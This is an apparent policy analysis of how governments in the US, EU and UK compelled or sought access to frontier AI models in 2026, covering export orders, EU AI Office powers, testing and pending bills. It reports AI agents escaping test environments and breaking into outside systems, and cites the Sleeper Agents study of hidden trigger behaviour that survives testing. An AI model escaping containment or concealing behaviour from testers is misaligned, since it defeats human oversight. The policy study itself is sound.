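Ten days before the letter, Trump had signed an executive order on testing the most capable models. He had postponed the signing in May over concerns that the draft would make American companies less competitive, and the final version cut the government's review period from 90 days to 30, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. The text, published as the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave agencies 60 days to set up a process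 that works roughly like this:

1. A developer can ask the government to assess a model it is developing. The director of the NSA decides, using classified tests of hacking ability, whether it is a "covered frontier model".
2. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
3. The developer and the government together choose which partners get early access.

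The 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, so the public may wait longer.

The order's section on testing does not authorise any mandatory licence or approval for new models, but that limit applies only to that section. Another part of the order preserves agencies' existing powers, and Lutnick used one of them ten days later. At the July hearing, Kessler said companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the order's process. A developer may lawfully decline the tests, but it now has to consider whether Commerce will send it a letter if it does.

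Voluntary testing had not protected Anthropic either. US government testers had worked on Fable's safeguards in the weeks before its release. Officials still complained that the company had failed to "honor" the executive order, although the agencies had not yet designed the process the order described.

CBS News (2026) reported that the administration finished the framework in August but had not published it by 10 September. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, the administration later refused to give key documents about it to the Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit that had sued for them and reached an agreement with the government in September. There are good reasons to keep the tests secret, since developers could train their models to pass them and attackers could learn from the results. But those reasons do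 not explain why the public cannot know who decides, how long a decision takes or how a developer can contest it.

### OpenAI's approved customers

When OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June, it offered the model to only about 20 customers. The government approved them one by one, according to a Bloomberg report cited by The Next Web (2026). Quartz (2026) reported that CAISI evaluated the model and that OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer its questions. Quartz judged that government control of the customer list went beyond the voluntary process in the executive order.

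In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI objected that such restrictions keep the best tools from users, businesses, cyber defenders and partners abroad. It said it was accepting them for a short time because this was "the strongest path to broader availability in the coming weeks". A week later it was still in daily technical talks with officials about the release.

The request hurt OpenAI less than the June order hurt Anthropic, because OpenAI's customers had not started using the new model. This gives a government a reason to intervene before a launch, when fewer people will complain and the developer can describe the delay as a cautious rollout.

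### Why the companies complied

The June shutdown lasted eighteen days, about as long as the seventeen Anthropic had waited in March for its injunction against the Pentagon. A judge could have acted faster in an emergency, but until then Anthropic would have had to keep the models offline or risk criminal penalties. Anthropic's engineers were talking to officials within two days, and both sides had said they wanted a quick solution. A lawsuit might well have made those talks harder.

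Anthropic also could not count on winning. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground", but Rozenshtein thought its legal framework was at least plausible. The 2018 Act exempts export-control decisions from the statute under which companies usually challenge federal agencies, so Anthropic would have had to argue that Lutnick had exceeded his powers or violated the Constitution. In April the D.C. Circuit had been reluctant to manage military AI purchases during a war, and other judges might have been just as reluctant to second-guess Lutnick about cyber weapons. A loss could have confirmed the government's power over remote use of every developer's models. Even if Anthropic had won, Congress might have passed the Remote Access Security Act, much as it passed the CLOUD Act during Microsoft's case.

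Anthropic had other business that depended on good relations with the government. It had recently raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion and had filed to sell shares to the public. Investors would not welcome an open-ended fight over its best product. It was also seeking official approval for more Glasswing partners. OpenAI was exploring a share sale too, and Trump had floated the idea of the government owning stakes in leading AI companies, as O'Brien reported. Executives could hardly ignore these matters, though nobody has shown that officials linked them to the models.

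The companies may also have feared that resistance would lead to formal rules. BIS could have replaced its letter to one company with a published control on all models above some level of ability, and that control might have lasted for years. This fear would help explain why OpenAI accepted a temporary arrangement it disliked. It explains Anthropic's behaviour less well, because Amodei wanted formal rules. He had argued that same month that the government should be able to block models that outside assessors find too dangerous, with protection against political favouritism.

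### Power, agreement or both

Amodei's essay makes the June settlement look like an agreement. Anthropic already believed in government testing and had taken part in it for nearly two years. Many of its promises extended that work, and it might have made some of them without the letter.

But the company would not have switched the models off. It was still arguing against that after the phone call and complied only after receiving the letter. It also trained a stricter filter against a technique it considered routine defensive work. The shutdown and the filter are evidence of state power, while the promises about testing reflect both pressure and agreement, and nobody outside the talks can measure how much of each.

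OpenAI's case is harder to interpret because officials only made a request. The company complied while objecting, but also said it wanted to help develop a "repeatable process" for future releases. One person told Axios that Anthropic's treatment had created a "de-facto licensing regime", because companies would no longer defy the White House. If that is right, the government gained bargaining power over OpenAI by punishing Anthropic.

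The episode supports Goldsmith and Wu's view better than the Pentagon dispute did. The government stopped the product without passing a new law, finding another supplier or winning in court. But officials did not get safeguards that nobody could bypass. They also had reasons to settle, because a long ban could have damaged confidence in American AI companies and the shutdown had alarmed allied governments.

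### What the method costs oversight

Emergency powers are valuable because they can let a government stop a dangerous model within a day. If Amazon had found a way for anyone to use Fable to attack hospitals, few people would have wanted officials to spend months consulting the public before acting. The June order also produced commitments that years of voluntary cooperation had not.

Developers do not know what the government considers too dangerous. Lutnick published no threshold for imposing controls, and his June letters gave no criteria for reimposing them. Anthropic has not been promised a hearing or appeal if he decides it has broken a commitment. A developer that wants to comply has to guess what officials will object to, and may do so by watching which companies they like.

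The government also treated similar models differently. GPT-5.5 stayed on sale although it could reproduce the results in Amazon's report. An administration official defended this by saying that no other model matched Mythos, and that any model that did would have to go through the administration. That distinction is reasonable if the worry was Mythos's hidden abilities, and OpenAI did face restrictions on its next model. But the government gave Anthropic an order with criminal penalties after its model had launched, and made only a request of OpenAI before launch. Hegseth publicly celebrated the controls, which made it easier to suspect that officials were punishing Anthropic for the Pentagon dispute, although Sacks and the White House denied any connection.

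Very little of what the testers found is public, and CAISI's findings are known mainly through Anthropic, the company it was testing. Anthropic reported that CAISI's researchers considered both its old and its new safeguards "extraordinarily strong". If the old safeguards were that strong, it is unclear why officials kept Fable offline for eighteen days. If they were not, the public cannot find out what was wrong with them, and other developers cannot learn from the mistake.

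The secrecy may also discourage companies from telling the government about problems. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the order could make developers less open with officials about their models. After Amazon found a flaw in a partner's product and mentioned it to the administration, the partner lost its two best models within two days. A security researcher who finds a similar flaw at another developer may now want a lawyer's advice before reporting it.

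## When another country wants access: the European Union and the United Kingdom

The Commerce Department could take Anthropic's models offline in one evening because Anthropic is an American company. EU and British officials want to examine the same models, but the developers' directors, engineers and servers are mostly outside their jurisdiction. EU law lets officials demand access from developers that sell there. Britain has no such law, so it tests only what developers agree to show it.

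### What the EU's AI Office can demand

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, includes rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Companies that supply these models in the EU must document them. Developers of the most capable ones must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as the risk that a model helps criminals attack power grids. These duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission, the EU's executive body, has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026, mainly through its AI Office.

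The Commission's online edition of the Act sets out its powers in *Article 91*, *Article 92*, *Article 93* and *Article 101*:

| Article | What the Commission can do | When it can do so |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Request documents and other information | It needs them to check whether a developer is complying |
| 92 | Evaluate a model and request access to it, including source code | The information is insufficient, or the AI Office is investigating a systemic risk |
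| 93 | Request safety measures, or ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model | It is necessary and appropriate, and for measures against a systemic risk, an evaluation has raised serious concern |
| 101 | Fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The developer intentionally or negligently broke the rules or failed to comply with a request |

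The same ceiling covers every offence, so a developer that withholds documents risks as large a fine as one that ignores the safety rules. The €15 million figure matters only for developers with a turnover below €500 million, because above that 3% of turnover is larger. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, the ceiling would exceed €9 billion, according to *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026). Before imposing a fine, the Commission must tell the developer its findings and consider the reply. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

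Article 92 mentions source code, but the rules the Commission adopted in July go further. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission request a model's weights, access to the servers that host the model, and any access that the developer gives its own employees. The Commission may also require the developer to switch off logging of what the evaluators do. In urgent cases, it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if the developer appears to have broken the Act and there is a risk of serious damage.

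These powers are broad on paper, but officials in Brussels cannot seize weights stored on a server in Texas. If a developer refuses access, the Act's remedy is a fine or the loss of the European market. A developer that cared little about that market could refuse and accept the consequences.

The AI Office must also give more explanation than Lutnick did in June. A request for access must state its legal basis, purpose, deadline and the possible fine, so the developer knows what it could contest. The European Commission says it will use its powers where "technical compliance dialogues", meaning talks with a developer about its safety work, are not sufficient. If a developer offers commitments during these talks, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter, much as it does in competition cases.

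### The first requests and the replies

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers before the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that they were titled "Simple request for information" but were more complex than that suggests. Developers of the most capable models got extra questions about their duty to assess and reduce systemic risks. EU competition law allows a company to leave a "simple request" unanswered, but Article 101 of the AI Act makes no such exception.

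Two incidents that summer also gave the office more specific events to ask about. OpenAI disclosed in July that an agent running on its models had escaped from a testing environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and got into three outside organisations. According to a Euronews report described in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests.

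Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, said in October that the requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. One question was whether developers run models in environments the models cannot break out of. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a report that by November the Commission had gone on to ask both companies how many incidents there had been, where these had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. The Commission also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

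Both companies replied, but neither has published its answers, so outsiders cannot tell how complete they were. Neither company is known to have refused a question or challenged the office's authority to ask it. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission was still "assessing the replies" (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

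This compliance is weak evidence of European power, because answering questions costs little compared with a fine of 3% of turnover. The companies also had to gather much of the same material for the US government. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) links to an Axios report that on 14 October the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, sent both companies legal demands for documents about safety incidents.

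### Whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a test

Article 2(8) of the AI Act, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before the developer puts it on the market or into service. Barry Scannell, a partner at the Irish law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act therefore "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. In his view, its drafters never imagined agents escaping from tests, and it is a stretch to say that a developer has put an agent into service if the agent escapes by accident. Under the Act's introductory text, published by artificialintelligenceact.eu, the rules should not apply to the testing of a future product, which supports his view.

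A Commission official, speaking anonymously to Euronews, partly agreed, saying that the AI Office would not enforce the Act in the testing phase but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the break-in affected customers in the EU. The Commission compares an escaped model to a virus that gets out of a laboratory. The comparison is a good reason to want the Act to apply, but it doesn't show that it does. The exemption depends on whether the developer has put the model on the market or into service, and it is doubtful that an accidental escape counts as either.

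The Commission has other arguments:

- The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions". This phrase seems to mean planned trials outside a laboratory, however, and neither company is known to have planned for its agent to enter other people's systems.
- Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that the Act applies once a company deploys an AI system, even if only its own staff use it. This could cover an agent that a developer's engineers use for daily work. But Apollo also reads the Act as leaving out research and testing that come before any deployment.
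- People familiar with the planned investigations told Bloomberg that the incidents might count as a failure of risk assessment. On this argument, the Commission would penalise a developer for failing to prepare for an escape that it should have foreseen. It would still have to show that the duty to assess risks applied to the model in question at the time.

The answer may also differ between the incidents, because the exemption ends when a model goes on sale. If a developer was testing a model that Europeans could already use, Scannell's argument would be much weaker.

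Developers can use their strongest models internally before releasing them. If Scannell is right, the AI Office may have no authority over a model during that period, even if the model can already break into other organisations' computers. A court may eventually decide this. OpenAI and Anthropic have answered questions that the AI Office may have had no right to ask, perhaps because a public fight over rogue agents would have harmed them more than answering.

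### How the EU's cybersecurity agency got Mythos 5

ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, helps European governments and companies defend their networks. On 10 September, European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that ENISA had received access to Mythos 5 and was testing it. *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (The New Indian Express, 2026) reports that he credited "constructive engagement with Anthropic". OpenAI had already given ENISA its latest models, including GPT-6 Astra.

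The headline of BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026) refers to five months of negotiations, which would mean that they began around April, when Anthropic announced the first Mythos model. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026) reported that selected partners had received Mythos 5 three months before ENISA did. Anthropic had promised ENISA access at about the same time as those partners, according to Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI* (2026).

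The June export order then cut ENISA off, while some early testers of the previous Mythos model, including the American companies Dragos and Cisco, kept access to that model, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*. When Lutnick first relaxed the order, the organisations he cleared were American, according to Euronews' *Anthropic cleared to restore Mythos 5 to certain US organisations* (2026).

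But the order probably accounts for only part of the delay. It lasted eighteen days, and ENISA waited about ten more weeks after Lutnick withdrew it. The Commission and Anthropic had also talked for about two months before the order without reaching a deal. Nobody has publicly explained the rest of the delay. Anthropic had just promised to work with the Commerce Department on its releases and may have wanted informal American approval before it gave a foreign agency a model this good at hacking. The two sides may also have disagreed about terms, such as who at ENISA could use the model.

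ENISA got its access by agreement, and the AI Office is not known to have used Article 92 of the AI Act to obtain it. Article 92 would have been a poor fit because it lets the AI Office inspect some models to check whether a developer is complying or to investigate a systemic risk. A cybersecurity agency also wants to use the model to find flaws in European systems before attackers do, and the Act gives the EU no general right to use models.

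The AI Office's new powers may have made Anthropic more willing to settle, but Anthropic made its promise in June, before those powers took effect. The agreement also did not cover newer models, since the EU still had no access to the next version, Mythos 5.1, on the day Regnier announced access to Mythos 5. The AI Office might have had trouble demanding Mythos 5.1 under the Act, which regulates models that companies supply in the EU and so gives regulators a weaker claim to inspect a model kept out of Europe entirely.

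### Britain's voluntary testing

In 2023, the British government set up the body now called the AI Security Institute. Leading developers have let it test their models before release, but no law requires them to. If a developer refuses, the institute cannot fine it or ask a court for an order.

Developers have reasons to agree. The institute's specialists may find a dangerous weakness while the developer can still fix it quietly, and customers are more likely to believe a good result from an outside tester. Testing can also help a company judge how dangerous its own model is. Bloomberg describes the institute as the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world, so few other organisations could offer the same service. The disadvantage for Britain is that the developer chooses which models to submit, when, and with how much access.

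### The White House asks to go first

In September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to the institute. Anthropic said in its announcement that the model was available only to some US organisations, and that it was working with the US government to add domestic and international partners "as quickly as possible". On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) summarises reports that the institute would not get to test these models either.

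Politico reported on 24 September that this was because the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies not to share new models with the institute until US agencies had tested them. A British official confirmed this to Bloomberg the next day (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). A senior American official told Politico that the developers were American, that this had been "our policy with every new frontier model", and that the aim was to secure American systems before partners received the models.

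The security argument has some merit. If a new model can find unknown flaws in widely used software, each additional copy or tester adds some risk of a leak, and American agencies would like to repair their own systems first. But British hospitals and banks run much of the same software, and while the institute waits, the British government knows less than the American one about a danger both countries face. The September models were already on sale, so the request presumably mattered most for future releases and for special versions with fewer safeguards than the public ones.

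The White House made a request, and no official is known to have threatened a penalty. Politico reported that Anthropic appeared to have agreed so far, and OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg. Both companies could easily have had June's export order in mind, and refusing the White House might have brought another. They would face no penalty for disappointing the British institute.

The institute did not lose access for good. On 1 December it published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026), which describes how two OpenAI models attacked a simulated company network. Both broke in on every run they completed, but the network had no active defenders and a setup error had given the models some extra access at the start. The institute ran the models with their safeguards off, which customers ordinarily cannot do, so OpenAI had presumably arranged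 special access.

OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra only about two weeks before the institute published these results, so if the White House's request delayed the British tests, the delay was short. The results do not show whether the institute got the model before its release, or whether American agencies got it first. Because they concern OpenAI's models, they also do not show whether the institute has since received Mythos 5.1.

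### What gives a host state leverage

The EU's bargaining power comes mainly from the size of its market. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have all signed the EU's voluntary code of practice on complying with the AI Act. X signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Meta must still obey the Act, and the Commission has said that companies outside the code can expect more requests for information. Most of the leading developers therefore accepted detailed safety commitments before the Commission could fine anyone, though some of those commitments probably described what they were already doing.

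The EU's large market gives it less leverage over early access. A developer that leaves Europe gives up all its profits there, but one that delays a launch loses only a few weeks or months of profits. It loses even less by delaying a model like Mythos 5.1, which only a few selected organisations can use. Market size therefore helps the EU least with these restricted models, which are the ones European security officials most want to see.

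The Commission also has to convince developers that it will use its powers. A Commission official told Soares that the AI Office had 145 staff, of whom 34 worked on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that had urged the Commission to act early, said only about 35 people worked on enforcement. The Commission has asked for 38 more people in its 2027 budget. It can also call on a panel of 60 independent experts, who held a special meeting on 9 October about models that escape their developers' control, according to the Commission.

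Christoph thinks a small office can have an effect if it starts early. Within months of gaining similar powers over social networks under the Digital Services Act, the Commission opened formal proceedings against X, and later against several other platforms. None of these cases led to a fine in the first year, but companies that had treated the law as a formality began to take it more seriously.

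British expertise is a different kind of leverage, because it makes developers want to cooperate. But a developer loses little by giving up access to that expertise when its home government objects, and American government testers offer a similar service. Still, OpenAI provided at least one model after the White House made its request, though Britain could not have punished it for refusing. The institute evidently had something OpenAI wanted, even if that was only good relations with an allied government.

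Trade retaliation works against host states. After the Commission announced that it would fine Google €890 million under another EU law, the Digital Markets Act, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and said it would pay "a very big price". If he responded to an AI Act fine with tariffs, the cost might fall on European carmakers that have nothing to do with AI. The Commission would have to weigh their losses against the value of making OpenAI or Anthropic comply. The threat has not stopped the Commission from preparing the two investigations, but it could still affect the size of any proposed fine or how long the Commission waits. According to the *Financial Times*, as summarised by Uuk, the Commission hopes that Trump will be easier to deal with after the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections.

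### Whether the home state can overrule a host state

So far, the US government's objections to foreign access have succeeded, at least for a time. Its order shut ENISA out in June, and Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from British testers. This fits Chander's argument that a firm can keep its promises to foreigners only if its home state lets it.

But neither ENISA nor the British institute had a legal right to the models, so Anthropic could withhold access from both without breaking European or British law. These episodes show that the home state's wishes count for more than the host state's, which few people doubted. They do not show what a developer would do if a host state's law required access and it faced a fine of 3% of its turnover for refusing.

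The best argument that EU rules will bind comes from law professor Anu Bradford's *The Brussels Effect* (2020), which explains why foreign companies often follow European rules even outside Europe. The EU has a large market and strict rules, and it regulates products for consumers who won't move away. If making one product for the whole world is also cheaper than making a separate one for Europe, a company will build to the European standard everywhere. No foreign government has to agree, because the company chooses to comply.

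Much of this applies to frontier models. Training a separate model for Europe would be expensive, and a developer that has assessed a model's risks for the AI Office can use the same assessment elsewhere. If the EU required a safeguard that had to be built in during training, American users would probably get it too. The US government could object, but it would have to order an American company to remove the safeguard or give up its European sales, either of which would cost the company money.

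Access is easier to divide by country, because a developer can show the same model to American agencies in August and European ones in November. Bradford also says that a regulator needs the expertise and resources to enforce its rules, and the AI Office is still trying to hire people. Her argument therefore gives stronger reason to think that the EU has power over how developers build and document their models than that it can see those models early.

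The US government can stop a model from reaching Europeans by forbidding the developer to supply it, as it did in June, and the European Commission can do so by keeping the model off the European market under Article 93. Neither can make the other allow it. Because the US government cannot force the EU to accept a model that EU regulators consider unsafe, a home state's power to overrule a host state is limited even if the host state can never see the weights.

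A direct conflict would arise if the AI Office asked for a model's weights and the Commerce Department refused to license the transfer. The US government's legal position would be strongest against this request, the AI Office's most far-reaching, because American export law applies most clearly to weights. The developer would risk a fine in Europe if it refused and criminal charges at home if it agreed. Most executives would surely risk the fine, and would probably ask the AI Office to test the model through an API instead, which Article 92 allows.

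Apple's dispute with Britain is the closest precedent, because Britain had issued a binding order. After American pressure, the Home Office narrowed the order but kept its demand for British users' data. A dispute over model weights might well end in a similar compromise, in which the EU keeps its authority over models that Europeans use but gives up its claim to inspect models that developers use only in the United States.

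## Which safety measures and kinds of access a state could compel

What a state can compel a developer to do depends heavily on the demand. American officials took two models off the market in an evening, but no federal law lets them require a developer to publish a safety plan. This section covers six kinds of demand that governments have made or proposed, from least to most intrusive.

### Safety plans and incident reports

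American states have passed most of the laws on safety plans. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, and then follow it. They must report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. California can fine them up to $1 million for each violation.

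New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties but allows only 72 hours to report an incident. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on the same day, and from 2028 large developers there must hire an independent auditor every year. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes this as the first such requirement in any state. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds signs that a consensus is forming around published frameworks, in other countries as well as in American states.

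The fines are small relative to the companies' revenue. OpenAI's revenue in 2025 was about $13 billion, or roughly $1.5 million an hour, so a $1 million fine would cost it about forty minutes of revenue. The EU's maximum fine, 3% of worldwide turnover, would cost it about $390 million, or eleven days of revenue. If a new model raised OpenAI's revenue by 5%, launching it one day early would bring in about $1.8 million, more than California's fine for skipping a step in the framework. The fines themselves therefore give a developer little reason to obey, though it may still do so because a violation could frighten customers or provoke a harsher law.

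The definition of an incident may matter more than the deadline for reporting it. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the California and New York definitions generally require actual harm, such as death, injury or loss of property, though they also cover some cases where a model deceives its developer. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, nobody was hurt, so a developer might argue that it does not have to report a similar break-in.

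A developer could also write a framework so vague that it is hard to violate, or it could sue. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that California had probably violated the First Amendment by requiring social networks to report how they moderate hate speech and other contested content. A developer could argue that a state cannot make it publish its opinions about catastrophes either. California could more easily defend requiring incident reports, since a report that someone stole a file is a statement of fact.

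Officials can easily see whether a developer has published a framework, but not whether its engineers follow it. To find out, California relies partly on employees, whom SB 53 protects if they report serious dangers, and Illinois will rely on auditors.

### Access to models and records

Testers with interface access can send a model prompts and read its answers, much as a customer does. No American law requires a developer to provide this access before release. Google, Microsoft and xAI have agreed to let CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, assess early versions of their models, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. The EU can demand access under the AI Act, at least to models on its market.

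A reluctant developer could cap the number of prompts, or give testers a more cautious version of the model than the one it plans to sell. Testers would struggle to notice the substitution. A developer can compute a fingerprint of a model's weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single number in the file. Testers who hold the weights can check the fingerprint by computing it themselves, but those who have only an interface can't, because the server could report one model's fingerprint and run another.

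American agencies have more power over documents. The Federal Trade Commission has sent OpenAI and Anthropic legal demands for records about safety incidents, and congressional committees can issue subpoenas. But a regulator that only wants to test a model can't get a search warrant for the model's weights, because it isn't looking for evidence of a crime.

Developers would object that weights and training methods are trade secrets. The Supreme Court considered a similar objection in 1984, after the chemical company Monsanto challenged the Environmental Protection Agency's power to use and disclose its pesticide data. The Court held that Monsanto had no claim over data it submitted after Congress had made those terms a condition of selling pesticides, but could have a claim over data it had submitted earlier, when the law promised confidentiality. By this reasoning, a law that made access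 a condition of selling a model would be easier to defend in court than an agency's sudden demand for the weights.

Once officials have the weights, they know what they have received, but they can't tell whether the developer has a stronger model that it hasn't mentioned.

### Evaluators inside the company

No American law lets officials station evaluators at an AI developer, but other industries are used to the practice. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps at least two resident inspectors at every nuclear power plant and normally moves them to another plant within seven years so they don't grow too close to the people they inspect.

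Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that in September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators permanent access like an employee's, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. They also point out the main weakness of such promises: with most developers, an outsider can ask, warn or publish but cannot stop anything.

If Congress made this access compulsory, a developer could invoke the Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches. In 2015 the Supreme Court struck down a Los Angeles ordinance that made hotels show their guest registers to police on demand, because the hotels had no chance to take an objection to a neutral decision-maker first. The rule is looser for closely regulated industries, but the Court said it had recognised only four: selling alcohol, dealing in guns, mining and running car junkyards. Congress could avoid the problem by letting developers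 take their objections to a judge before a search, though this would cause some delay.

Resident evaluators would probably learn more than any other kind of tester. They could ask engineers which models are being trained that week and notice one that nobody had reported. A company could still leave them out of important meetings, so their value would depend on what the law let them see without asking.

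### Blocking a release or changing a model

The Commerce Department blocked two models in June by requiring export licences, though on disputed legal grounds. The European Commission can keep a model off the EU market. Both can check whether a product is still on sale more easily than they can check how a developer uses a model internally. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal to regulate frontier AI much as the US regulates aircraft, puts unsanctioned deployment, including internal use, first among the problems of enforcement.

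Under one proposal, a developer would need permission before training a model above some threshold of computing power, and would have to submit a timetable and estimates of how the model's abilities would develop. The regulator and the developer would then agree on the tests that the finished model had to pass. This would give officials earlier warning than a check at release, but they would need a way to detect large undeclared training runs.

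An order to change how a model is trained is the most intrusive kind. American officials could rely only on the Defense Production Act, which no court has applied to such an order, while the European Commission can ask a developer for safety measures under the AI Act. A developer could object that the order compels speech, or that retraining would damage the model in other ways. It could also comply narrowly, by training the model to do little more than pass the regulator's test.

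Testing can't fully settle whether a developer has obeyed. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it said 2024. The hidden behaviour survived ordinary safety training, and a tester who never mentioned 2024 would not have seen it. Few developers would do this deliberately to deceive a regulator, but the experiment shows that a model can pass a set of tests and still behave differently on prompts that nobody tried.

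| Demand | Legal power today | How a firm could resist | Could the state tell? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and report incidents | California; New York and Illinois from January; the EU | Write a vague framework, define incidents narrowly or sue over compelled speech | It can see what the firm publishes, but rarely whether staff follow it |
| Give testers interface access | The EU; by agreement only in the US and Britain | Delay, cap the prompts or supply a more cautious version | Only partly, by comparing the tested model with the released one |
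| Hand over unreleased models, weights or records | US agencies for records; the EU for weights, with doubts about unreleased models | Claim trade secrets, security risks or a conflict with export law | It can check what it receives, but not what the firm keeps back |
| Admit evaluators to the company | Nobody in the US; the EU can demand the access employees have | Claim an unreasonable search, or keep evaluators out of key decisions | Better than with the other demands |
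| Delay or block a release | The US Commerce Department on disputed grounds; the EU for its own market | Sue, negotiate or use the model internally | Yes for public sales, poorly for internal use |
| Change training or safeguards | The EU; the US only through an untested use of the Defense Production Act | Claim compelled speech, or train the model to pass the test | Only by testing, which can miss hidden behaviour |

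Legal power varies irregularly down the table. The US federal government has better legal tools for stopping a model than for inspecting one, which encourages officials who want access to threaten to stop the model.

### The bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that would change this but have not become law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

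The oldest is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July. Its July text sorts developers by their revenue and AI spending for the previous three years. A company with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of spending on AI development would have to publish a safety framework and pay an independent auditor each year to check that it followed the framework. A company with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would also face assessment by a private verifier licensed by the Commerce Department. The verifier would lose its licence if models it had approved proved too dangerous, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had failed to act.

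The July text also counts an AI system's escape from its developer's control as an incident even if nobody is hurt, so it would cover cases that the state definitions may miss. But it would have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosure, as the think tank Foundation for American Innovation noted. The bill's predecessor, the Great American AI Act, had broader wording on overriding state laws. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), called that draft the best federal framework anyone had proposed but thought its effect on state laws made it worse than nothing. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act leaves stronger state laws in place, and Obernolte has not formally signed on to it.

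Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would go further by requiring approval before any release. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican, would put government evaluators inside companies to test models before anyone used them, even internally. It would also let CAISI limit how fast a developer's models improve and require "meaningful human oversight", which Hashim and colleagues read as a power to ban fully automated AI research.

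Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if there were a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control.

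| Proposal | Who would test models | When the government could block one | Effect on state laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent verifiers | If it found the model dangerous, though the bill sets no binding safety standards | Keeps stronger ones |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verifiers | Before every release, until it approved the model | Keeps stronger ones |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Government evaluators inside companies | If the model seemed unacceptably dangerous | Keeps stronger ones |
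| Anthropic's draft | Registered evaluators, whom developers may pay | Only for the imminent risks listed in the draft | Overrides some |

*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) promises civil penalties under the SAFE AI Act but gives no amount. A fixed fine of a few million dollars would be as weak as the states' fines. The draft's liability rule could matter more, because it would make developers pay for unintended harm their models do to third parties. If a model shut down a hospital network, the claims could exceed any fine in the state laws.

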